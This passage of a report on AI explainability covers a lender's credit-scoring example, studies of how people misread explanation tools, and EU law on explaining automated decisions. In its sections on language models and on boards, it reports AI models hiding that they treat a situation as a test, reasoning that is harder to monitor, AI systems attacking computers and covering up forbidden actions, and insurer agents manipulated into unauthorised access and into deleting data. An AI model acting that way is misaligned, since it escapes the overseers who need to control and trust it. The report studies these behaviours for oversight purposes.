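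The other 30 or so described what their organisations had deployed. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values, and engineers were its most common users. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments, of which five served engineers, three served staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people affected.

A company that analysed video of drivers had trained one detector for smiles and another for raised cheeks. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the output, showed that the cheek detector relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could see this in a single video but had no easy way to tell how widespread such problems were, because they couldn't combine the heatmaps from 100 million frames into anything useful. To reduce the problem, the company trained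 separate models for signs that experts considered important, such as yawns and closed eyes, and used a simple model to combine their outputs into a judgment of drowsiness.

An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the method kept picking out the same few unusual drivers, who influenced everybody's premium. That list might help an engineer clean up the data, but a driver would learn nothing from it.

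Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice, so they were probably keener on explanation than is typical. Even there, engineers sometimes had no way to act on what they found. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 participants. One worked with language models that confused Paris Hilton, Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris, and the organisation had no procedure for data scientists to expose and correct such confusions. Another participant said that data scientists knew about explanation methods but were "clueless about how to use" them.

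### Data scientists misreading their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested that complaint. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in a 1994 US census dataset on income. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received the data, a trained model, an explanation tool with a tutorial, and questions.

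| Problem | How the researchers planted or raised it | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of high earners with 38, the average | 4 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice in different forms | 3 |
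| Arbitrary bands | Divided weekly working hours into four crude groups | 3 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 |

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Finding the two that most people caught depended more on general experience than on reading a chart closely. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The chart accurately showed the strange peak at age 38, which came from the planted error. One participant noticed the peak and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

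A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience produced similar results. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant in a chart explaining one prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for release as the others did. Across the survey, about two-thirds considered the model ready.

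Participants who used a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature, read the charts more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, though people looking at one had also misinterpreted the same spike at age 38.

The survey participants could not explore the data, which probably made the errors harder to find. They also had nobody to ask. A colleague who knew how the company filled in missing ages might have quickly explained the peak.

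### What developers do now

Recent studies suggest that many developers work without explainability tools. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. Seven of the organisations personalised what readers saw, but none of the interviewees reported using an explainability algorithm. They debugged their recommenders by manually checking the results, and daily operations usually took priority over transparency. However, some teams had built visual displays that helped engineers talk to the newsroom.

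Checking by hand can be reasonable. If a football fan's front page fills up with recipes, an engineer may find the fault faster by looking at the fan's reading history than by running SHAP. But people only check for failures they can imagine. Mistakes in news recommendation also do fairly little harm, so a bank's developers might well behave differently.

Researchers are more likely to use explanation methods, but not all of them rely on post-hoc ones. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research should put foundations before ad-hoc methods, includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Eighteen used interpretable models, and nine of those used nothing else. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in industry.

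Model-level explanation is most useful to a developer when it leads directly to a repair. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that experts have chosen and then use only those to reach a result. In an earlier study of knee X-rays, the model's performance improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts it had got wrong. However, experts have to choose and label the concepts, and those chosen for knees are of little use for lungs.

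Before changing a model based on an explanation, a developer should check that the explanation describes something the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Feature attribution and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. The simplest such test for a developer is to run the method on an untrained copy of the network. If the resulting explanation looks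 just as convincing, the developer should distrust the method.

### Systems built on language models

Developers of chatbots and agents can look for reasons in the model's own words, its internal activity or a log of its actions. Suppose the lender tries out an agent, a language model that can open files and use other software, to check applicants' payslips. The agent rejects a payslip and writes that the employer's name didn't match the application. If the log shows that the agent never opened the payslip, this stated reason can't be right. A tool that reads the model's internal activity might help establish what led the model to give it.

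A model's stated reason for an answer is easy to obtain and anyone can read it, but it is also text the model generated, and it may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Developers have more reason for caution with recent models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

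These findings mean that a developer can't take a harmless-looking explanation as proof that nothing else affected the output. They don't show that stated reasons are usually false, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write down the steps it used, and neither finding shows how often it leaves something out.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give a concrete case of such an omission. Their tool works on activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text:

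1. One language model turns an activation into a written description.
2. A second language model tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone.
3. Training rewards both models for making the rebuilt numbers closer to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated in some cases that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this. That omission matters to developers because a model may behave differently once it is in use.

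The descriptions can mislead too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training rewards descriptions for allowing the second model to rebuild the numbers, and doesn't directly reward them for being readable or true, so they confirmed their case studies with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviour, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because the researchers knew what the agents were supposed to find.

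Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a network works by breaking it down into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey explains that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. The team already uses descriptions of internal activity for monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

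Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two teams changing their priorities doesn't prove that a complete account is impossible, but a developer with a failing product can't wait for one and is better off asking a narrower question, such as whether the model was treating a customer's message as a test.

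### Logs of what agents did

Tools like these need access to the model's activations. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet normally doesn't have that access, but it can still log what its own system does. Logs matter more when several agents pass work to each other, because one agent can treat another's mistake as fact.

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five included product managers and designers. One participant wanted to know "at every moment, what does this agent know", because wrong information could enter at any point. After a failure, another would check which information the agents fetched, which tool they picked, how they interacted, and why they made each choice.

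Developers can answer most of that list from a log. It can record that the payslip agent opened the wrong file and sent a second agent a message that the income was unconfirmed. It can't record the agent's reasons in the same way, because any reason in it is text the agent wrote, which may not be why it acted. A developer who reads "chose this file because it was the most recent" should check the dates of the files.

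The "catch-22" in the title is that organisations need transparency to rely on a system in the long run, but early customers mainly want proof that it works. According to one participant, developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected". By then, they can't recover any messages between agents that the system didn't save. It therefore makes sense to log messages, files, tool calls and the model version from the start, even if most of the logs go unread.

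Several participants thought that these detailed views should be for developers, and that users needed a summary and a clear statement of what the system can't do. Naik and colleagues asked them to describe their practices and did not test whether logs helped anyone find a fault faster. Still, the participants had built these systems and used them in their own work, so their requests come from experience.

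### Building on a model from another company

*Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 71 people at 10 private organisations, including developers, lawyers, managers and users. In its example, one company publishes a language model, a second builds a product on it, and a third buys the product. The second company's lawyers may have to ask the first where it got its training data. The third company's quality team needs to know whether the product works well enough for the company's own customers, although the company built neither the product nor the model.

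| Information that participants mentioned | Share of the 71 |
|---|---|
| Design decisions behind the model or system | 53% |
| The system's rationale for an output | 47% |
| The model's limits | 22% |
| How developers evaluated it | 18% |
| Ways to trace errors and outputs | 9% |
| A log of inputs and outputs | 4% |

The table shows only the needs people mentioned, so it leaves out any they hadn't noticed. Some deployers said they didn't know which harms AI could cause, so they couldn't ask about them. The low figure for logs may have the same cause, since the builders of multi-agent systems brought up logs repeatedly two years later.

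More than half of the participants mentioned design decisions. A model card may describe some of these decisions, but providers have reasons to leave information out. Participants cited trade secrets, the risk of helping attackers, and models that change too fast to describe accurately.

The team between the model's provider and the deployer cannot see how the model works, and often cannot see who uses the output or what happens to it. People who assessed quality said they needed to know who the customers and end-users were, for example to look for social biases that would affect them, but had no access to this information. The team can partly compensate by keeping a set of real cases with known answers and rerunning them whenever the provider changes the model. Those cases have to come from the deployer, so a contract requiring the deployer to send complaints and overrides to the developers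 may help them more than another explanation tool.

### A debugging note for the lender

The lender's developers wanted to know whether people who have just moved really miss more payments. The accounts team has now given them records of phone payments, and they write this note:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Symptom | In the past year, staff overruled 60 of 300 refusals of people who had moved within two years, but only 30 of 600 other refusals. |
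| Slice of data | 400 accepted phone customers with an average of 1 year at their address, and 400 with an average of 8 years. Both groups have the same points for income, missed payments and debt. |
| Model-level finding | The address lowers the recent movers' log-odds by 0.70 compared with the other group. In that group, 26 people fell three months behind in their first year, so the formula implies about 49 among the recent movers. The actual number was 28. |
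| Contextual cause | From 2015 to 2019, the lender posted reminders about car loans, and many went to recent movers' old addresses. Phone customers get reminders by text. |
| Fix | Remove the feature and raise the constant from 1.0 to 1.6, which keeps the average applicant's score the same. Refit every weight when enough phone contracts have ended. |
| Check | For six months, accept everyone who passes either formula. A year later, compare late payments among those who passed only the new one and those who passed only the old one. |

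The weight of 0.10 was accurate for the old car loans, so the developers needed the overrides to know where to look. Somebody in the accounts team then remembered the letters. The letters are a likely cause, though this has not been proven, but the case for removing the feature depends on the phone payments.

That case still needs the trial. Chance could account for part of the gap between 49 and 28. All 400 recent movers had also done well enough on the other features to be accepted, and people the lender refused might pay less reliably. The trial also covers long-standing residents, some of whom would not qualify under the new formula because they no longer get extra points for staying at the same address.

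Under the new formula, the refused applicant's log-odds are 1.5, a probability of 0.82, so she would get her phone even though her file wrongly records a missed payment. The error would stay there and count against her the next time she applied.

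## Explaining a system to business decision-makers

The developers can propose a new formula, but the manager in charge of lending decides whether to use it, sets the cut-off and answers for the losses. The clerks who read the scores decide many times a day whether to follow a score or pass the application on for a second look. These two groups need different information, though people often group them together as "business users". An executive like the manager needs to know what happens across thousands of cases if the organisation adopts a system or uses it differently. A professional such as the clerk, a doctor or a recruiter needs to know how far to rely on one output.

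Executives don't need a full account of the model. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin correctly for centuries without fully understanding how it works. The comparison works for executives as long as they remember that doctors learned what aspirin does by observing its effects on patients.

Executives are also short of time. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists the audience's expertise and time among the factors that should determine how much detail to give. One option it describes is a "user's manual" for the whole system, covering its objective, training data, known biases and warnings. The lender's half-page record already covers most of this, but the manager still can't use it to set a cut-off because it contains no figures for gains and losses.

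### Setting the lender's cut-off

The manager wants to know whether the cut-off of 0.80 is too strict. Past records can't show this because nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have paid. So for one month the lender accepts all 1,000 applicants, records their scores under the old formula, and waits to see who pays. A repaid contract earns the lender 60 euros, and a default costs it 400.

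| Score | People | Defaults | Profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or above | 700 | 35 | 25,900 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 120 | 30 | −6,600 |
| 0.70 to 0.80, moved within two years | 40 | 2 | 1,480 |
| 0.70 to 0.80, everyone else | 80 | 28 | −8,080 |

The month's profit at the current cut-off is 665 × 60 − 35 × 400 = 25,900 euros. Lowering the cut-off to 0.70 for everyone would reduce the profit to 19,300 euros, so a manager who saw only the first two rows would leave the cut-off alone. Lowering it only for people who had recently moved would raise the profit to 27,380 euros.

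A group breaks even when 60 × (1 − p) = 400 × p, where p is the share who default, so the break-even rate is 60/460, or 13%. Of the recent movers, 5% defaulted, compared with 35% of the others. But there were only 40 recent movers, and the 95% interval for 2 defaults in 40 runs from about 1% to 17%, so their true default rate could be above or below break-even. Four more defaults would have turned the gain into a loss of 360 euros. The result is still worth taking seriously, partly because the developers had singled out recent movers beforehand, on other evidence. Someone who tested dozens of groups after the trial would probably have found a profitable one by luck.

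The lender could have learned this for less money by accepting a random sample of the 180 people who scored below 0.70 instead of all of them. If the model's scores are accurate for this group, at least 54 of them defaulted, which cost the lender about 14,000 euros or more and left those customers in arrears.

Feature attributions could not have informed the manager's choice. They depend only on the applicant's inputs, the weights and the average applicant, and the lender had all of these before anyone had paid a bill. The attributions for the 40 recent movers would therefore be the same if 20 of them had defaulted instead of 2, and the 60 and 400 euros don't affect them. At most, the attributions could have prompted somebody to split the group by length of stay, but they could just as easily have misled the manager, who might have taken the low values for the address as a reason to keep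 refusing these people.

Even a measure of the model's accuracy could have left the manager without the answer. Scores between 0.70 and 0.80 imply that 20% to 30% of people will default, and 25% of the 120 did, so the manager could have read a true statement that the model was accurate in this range.

### A page for each reader

The manager could now lower the cut-off to 0.70 for recent movers for four months, which would bring in about 160 more of them. If 5% of all 200 defaulted, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 9%, safely below 13%. If the true rate is 17%, the four months would lose about 2,900 euros. (The developers' new formula would have much the same effect for these applicants, since it accepts every recent mover who scores at least 0.73 on the old one.)

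The manager and the clerk each get a page. The headings are the same, but hardly any of the entries are.

| | Manager in charge of lending | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to lower the cut-off to 0.70 for recent movers, for four months | Whether to follow the score or ask for a second look |
| Purpose | Accept more phone customers who will pay. The score was built to predict repayment of car loans. | Estimate whether this applicant will repay. The estimate comes from car loans. |
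| Expected gain | About 1,480 euros a month | A quick answer for most people: 665 of 700 who scored 0.80 or above paid. |
| Errors and their costs | A default costs 400 euros. Refusing someone who would have paid loses 60. | A wrong entry can cause a refusal, so read the missed payments out to the applicant. |
| Uncertainty | Between 1% and 17% may default. Above 13%, the lender loses money. | From 0.70 to 0.80, 38 of 40 recent movers paid, but only 52 of 80 others. |
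| Who is accountable | The manager, by name | A senior clerk corrects entries. The manager can overrule the score. |
| When to stop | When 21 of the 160 new customers are two months behind | When the product isn't a phone contract, or the applicant disputes an entry |

The manager's stopping point comes from the same arithmetic. If 21 of the 160 defaulted, the group would lose 60 euros overall. The lender counts a loan as defaulted after three months of missed payments, so a rule based on two months gives the manager some warning.

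It's important to set the number that counts as good enough before seeing the results. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, generally prefers this to choosing the number afterwards. It describes a large bank that expected a machine learning model to beat the simpler one its traders used. In tests, the new model didn't do so consistently, and its training data didn't represent the data it would meet in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

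The manager's page leaves out what applicants lose when they are refused. By the lender's accounts, which don't include that loss, a wrong acceptance costs nearly seven times as much as a wrong refusal.

### What finance professionals ask for

In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, from top executives to developers and regulators, to learn how people rank explainability against accuracy, compliance, cost and speed. The interviews took place between April and November 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each.

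The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and saw a system that lacked either one as a liability, however transparent it was. Speed and cost then determined whether a system was practical. Adoption also depended on ease of understanding, which influenced whether staff trusted a tool, used it and could defend its results.

This account is more useful than the usual idea of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because it suggests that a clear explanation won't make up for a system's inaccuracy, and that an accurate system may go unused if nobody can explain it to a client. But 20 people in such different jobs can't represent the industry, and what they say in interviews they would prioritize may differ from what they approve under a deadline.

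Evite and colleagues also describe how professionals use explanations. Most are comfortable with numbers but aren't AI specialists, and they may need to write a note for the file or answer a regulator's question. At the lender, the clerk could write a good note without knowing any of the weights: "Score 0.73. Applicant says the missed payment isn't hers. Passed to senior clerk."

Professionals may welcome explanations that don't help them, as the Portuguese job counsellors did. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* cites a survey in which users saw both strong advantages and strong disadvantages in explanations, and notes that developers have no standard way to find out which explanations users need. It also draws on earlier work to argue that a team must define a system's purpose before it can usefully ask them. That seems right for the clerk, who can't say what would help until somebody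 has decided whether the score is meant to decide applications or only sort them.

### What a provider has to tell a buyer

The lender built its own model, so the manager can ask the developers directly, but a manager who buys a model depends on what the vendor discloses. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets a minimum for what vendors must disclose about high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The duty applies to these credit systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

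The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must identify the provider and cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks (including those from foreseeable misuse), human oversight, expected lifetime and maintenance.

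Several of the most useful items come with qualifications such as "when appropriate", which give the provider some room to omit them. A buyer can require those items by contract now, whether or not the law covers the system. The lender can offer a vendor an unusually good test because it knows what happened to all 1,000 applicants from the trial month.

| Article 13 requires | The lender's contract could require |
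|---|---|
| The intended purpose | The product and the outcome that the vendor trained the model to predict |
| The expected accuracy, and circumstances that may affect it | Defaults at several cut-offs among the 1,000 trial applicants |
| Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | The same figures for recent movers and people under 25, with the size of each group |
| Specifications for the input data, or relevant information about the training data, "when appropriate" | Where the training data came from, their dates, and whom they leave out |
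| Changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | Notice of every change, and time to rerun the 1,000 cases before it takes effect |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs, "where relevant" | A record of each score with its inputs and the model version, which the lender keeps when the contract ends |

Model-level explanation covers only part of what Article 13 includes. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the article, connects explainability techniques to the items on explaining and interpreting the output. The system's purpose and error rates have to come from other sources. No provider can supply the 60 and 400 euro figures, because they depend on the lender's business, so the manager has to combine the vendor's error counts with the lender's own costs.

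Standard advice on contracts tends to concentrate on data protection. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide aimed mainly at small and medium-sized companies, recommends that contracts for outside AI services specify who is responsible for what, when the vendor deletes data and which subcontractors it uses, and bar the vendor from training on the customer's data without permission. A manager could secure all of these sensible terms and still not know how many recent movers default. The guide also warns that a company offering someone else's system under its own name can become a provider itself. A lender that rebranded a bought model might then have to write the instructions for it instead of getting them from the vendor.

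The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests that buyers also ask, before they sign, how much human oversight the vendor will provide when it releases a new version. If the vendor controls the versions of a generative system and the buyer can't go back to an earlier one, the draft recommends a contract that requires the vendor to supply timely information. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get all this from a large vendor, but if the vendor won't even run the 1,000 cases, the manager has a good reason to look elsewhere.

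### What supervisors expect boards to understand

A company's board is senior to the manager and responsible for many systems at once. The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 practices in October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary and that the final version added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers to the June draft.

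The draft expects directors to set limits on the use of AI with senior management, but not to follow the calculations. These limits might include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas. Directors should also choose what information they receive, such as risk and performance reports, failures and what staff did about them, and audits. Firms should tailor this information to the board and avoid undue complexity. Directors then use it to reassess whether the firm's approach to AI, including earlier decisions not to use AI for particular tasks, still fits its strategy.

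If a model is hard to explain, a firm can compensate with stricter limits on its use, more testing or closer human review. If these can't bring the risk within the firm's limits, the draft recommends that the firm consider a more explainable model, or no AI at all, "even if performance is inferior". This seems to conflict with the view of the professionals who told Evite and colleagues that accuracy was non-negotiable. The two views are compatible if "non-negotiable" means that a system must reach a minimum accuracy, since the more explainable model may reach it too.

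Boards need to know more about an AI agent than about a system that only produces a score, because an agent can act. DIGIT describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A page about an agent therefore needs to list what it can open, change or delete. Some banks already list the tools each agent can use in their central inventory of AI systems.

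The Maltese supervisor holds boards and senior management ultimately responsible for AI systems, according to GRC Report's *Malta Pushes Financial Firms to Treat AI as a Governance Issue*. In the United Arab Emirates, a non-binding guidance note classes credit approvals as "high-impact decisions" that call for more documentation, oversight and human involvement, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking and Finance in the UAE*.

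Like researchers, supervisors define explainability differently. According to the BIS, an international organisation owned by central banks, American agencies define it as how a system "uses inputs to produce outputs", while the OECD's principles focus on helping the people affected understand an outcome. A vendor could truthfully tell a board that a system is explainable in the first sense even if no customer could understand the explanation, so directors should ask who is supposed to understand it.

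In The Asian Banker's *European Commission shapes the next frontier of AI governance in finance*, the Commission official Kerstens argues that showing good governance and a legitimate purpose matters more than simplifying a model to make it explainable. He says firms should optimise a system for "the legitimate problem you're trying to solve". By that standard, the lender's board should worry more about a phone business that relies on predictions about car loans than about the four weights.

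The expected gain may be the hardest entry for a board to check. Some large financial groups in the draft had sent directors to master classes and set targets for productivity and cost, but acknowledged that good measures of the value AI produced were still hard to find.

### When the summary becomes sales material

The person who writes the page for an executive often wants the project to go ahead. At the lender, that person could write, "Accepting recent movers earns an extra 1,480 euros a month, and 95% of them pay." Both figures are correct for the trial month, but the manager couldn't tell from them that the group might lose money. The interval would show that risk, but it is easier to leave out when the summary is shorter.

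*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a broader version of this objection about the most advanced AI systems. It argues that the documents used to justify releasing them may stop reflecting the understanding that a responsible decision requires, both because pressure to work faster reduces scrutiny and because AI can now generate coherent-looking documents without anyone understanding the matter. Lenders face a milder form of this problem. Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn attributions and policy rules into plain text for client managers and call-centre staff, but this text may be plausible without matching the model it explains.

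The objection is largely right, and a better template won't change the writer's interest in getting approval. Two responses to the Financial Stability Board's consultation made a similar point. Certavixx Technologies complained that the draft describes controls without explaining how a board could verify that they work. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* points to a gap between what organisations attest to and what an independent assessor observes. EthicAI sells such assessments and Certavixx has a commercial interest too, but a director who reads "human oversight: yes" still needs a way to check whether that is true.

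The draft's partial answer is to keep testing and audit separate from development. At the lender, the accounts team could fill in the entries on errors and uncertainty, because it has the payment records and no stake in defending the formula. The draft also says that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A director could ask how many scores the clerks overruled last month and how many minutes they have for each application.

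Another safeguard is to check what the decision-maker has understood. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls for people to understand the relevant facts well enough to use them, and to be able to show auditors that they do. Before the manager signs, someone could ask what happens if 6 of the next 40 recent movers default. The manager has understood the page if they can say that the group would then lose money, but not if they only repeat that 95% of recent movers pay.

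*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for companies that develop medical AI, recommends a formal meeting before release. Everyone involved, including the executive responsible for the risk, reviews the results and decides whether the system is good enough, and someone takes minutes. If it isn't, they set new measures and assess it again. The meeting can become a formality, but minutes make it harder to lose an objection. Had the lender held such a meeting in 2023, its manager would have had to overrule the developers' objection to the car-loan target on the record.

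All of this takes time and money. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of burden that explanations can bring, from slower launches to implicit precedents that limit later decisions, and argue that an explanation is worthwhile only if its benefits to society outweigh them. An outside audit would make little sense for a four-month trial that is likely to lose 3,000 euros at worst, but it would be worth the money if the lender planned to use its car-loan score for mortgages.

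## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The refused applicant can't rerun the score or ask the developers why length of stay counts, so she depends on what the lender tells her. EU law sometimes sets a minimum for what the lender must disclose, and the leading court case on this began with a similar refusal.

### A contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) of 27 February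 2025, describes what CK got instead.

The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. According to this explanation, she should have got the phone.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself properly. The agency appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that CK already had enough information, although the agency had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and this time the judges had to say exactly what the agency owed her. They appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

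- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, as an age band would

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court agreed that she could not check it with less information, and in 2022 it asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR required that much disclosure.

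### What the Court required

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", which varies between the language versions of the law. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The German and English words can mean both easy to understand and of some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It did the same with "logic", which the Czech version translates as procedure and the Polish as principles. CK could therefore ask for all relevant information about the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form.

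The Court then considered the purpose of the right. People subject to a fully automated decision may give their point of view and contest the decision, but they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

This link to contesting the decision explains why paragraph 59 of the judgment rejects both a complex formula on its own and a detailed description of every step as ways to comply. Neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list would have given CK plenty to verify but perhaps very little she could understand. The Court also held that a complicated calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it.

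As an alternative, the Court suggests in paragraph 62 that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court doesn't require this kind of explanation.

A counterfactual alone wouldn't show the phone applicant the false entry in her file. In the next paragraph of the judgment, the court points out that people have a separate right to see and check the data itself. The two rights work best together, and a lender can easily satisfy both in one letter.

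As for CK's flattering score, she was entitled to see the profile the agency had actually produced for the phone operator. If that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result, the agency also had to explain the difference.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores that the expert wanted.

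The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to have a simple explanation ready, in the hope of not having to disclose technical details. This is sensible, and applicants may benefit too. But the Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information, and the judgment does not let CK check the explanation against the calculation herself. If an agency sent her a clear, plausible but false letter, she might never think to complain to someone who could check it.

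### What followed in Austria and Germany

There seems to be no published ruling on what CK finally received. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the trade association for credit agencies in a circular that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough. The explanation has to address the individual's own case, and agencies that fail to provide one risk a fine.

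The authority applied this approach to the credit agency KSV1870 in a dispute over an energy contract. According to the decision, which the privacy group noyb (2025) published in redacted form, the agency had violated the complainant's rights by automatically calculating and passing on a "RiskIndicator" and by failing to explain the logic behind it. The authority gave the agency four weeks to explain it.

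In April 2025, a German court in Bayreuth required a credit agency to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The court didn't accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. It also held that people can claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque automated processing causes.

The Bayreuth standard is closer to a feature attribution than anything in the CJEU's judgment is. A lender could meet the standard by giving the phone applicant a list of her Shapley values, but she still wouldn't know whom to call.

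Credit agencies also argue that they only calculate scores and somebody else decides. The CJEU largely rejected this defence in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox explains that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an Austrian court used this reasoning against an agency that had denied making any automated decisions.

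The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, has since limited the argument. A man had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021, and the data protection authority later ordered the agency to explain the logic. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal, finding that a mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019 and that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the lower court had established only that such a refusal was possible, not that anyone had made a concrete decision about him.

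This reading is defensible, since the GDPR links the right to an explanation with automated decisions. But to get an explanation from the agency, people may need to show that a shop acted on their score, and the shop holds that information. Five years after his first request, the man still had no right to the explanation. Someone who has just been turned down should therefore ask the company that refused them, in writing, whether it used a score and who produced it.

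The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It isn't clear how far the proposal has got, and the Austrian judges were still applying the existing rules in June 2026. A separate omnibus on AI became law in July 2026, but it leaves the GDPR unchanged.

### The role of the system and the main elements of the decision

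The lender might argue that CK's right doesn't cover its applicants, because a clerk makes the decision. Its clerks overrule about one refusal in ten, so they don't simply accept the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills this gap by covering decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final choice.

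The decision must have legal effects on someone or affect them similarly significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

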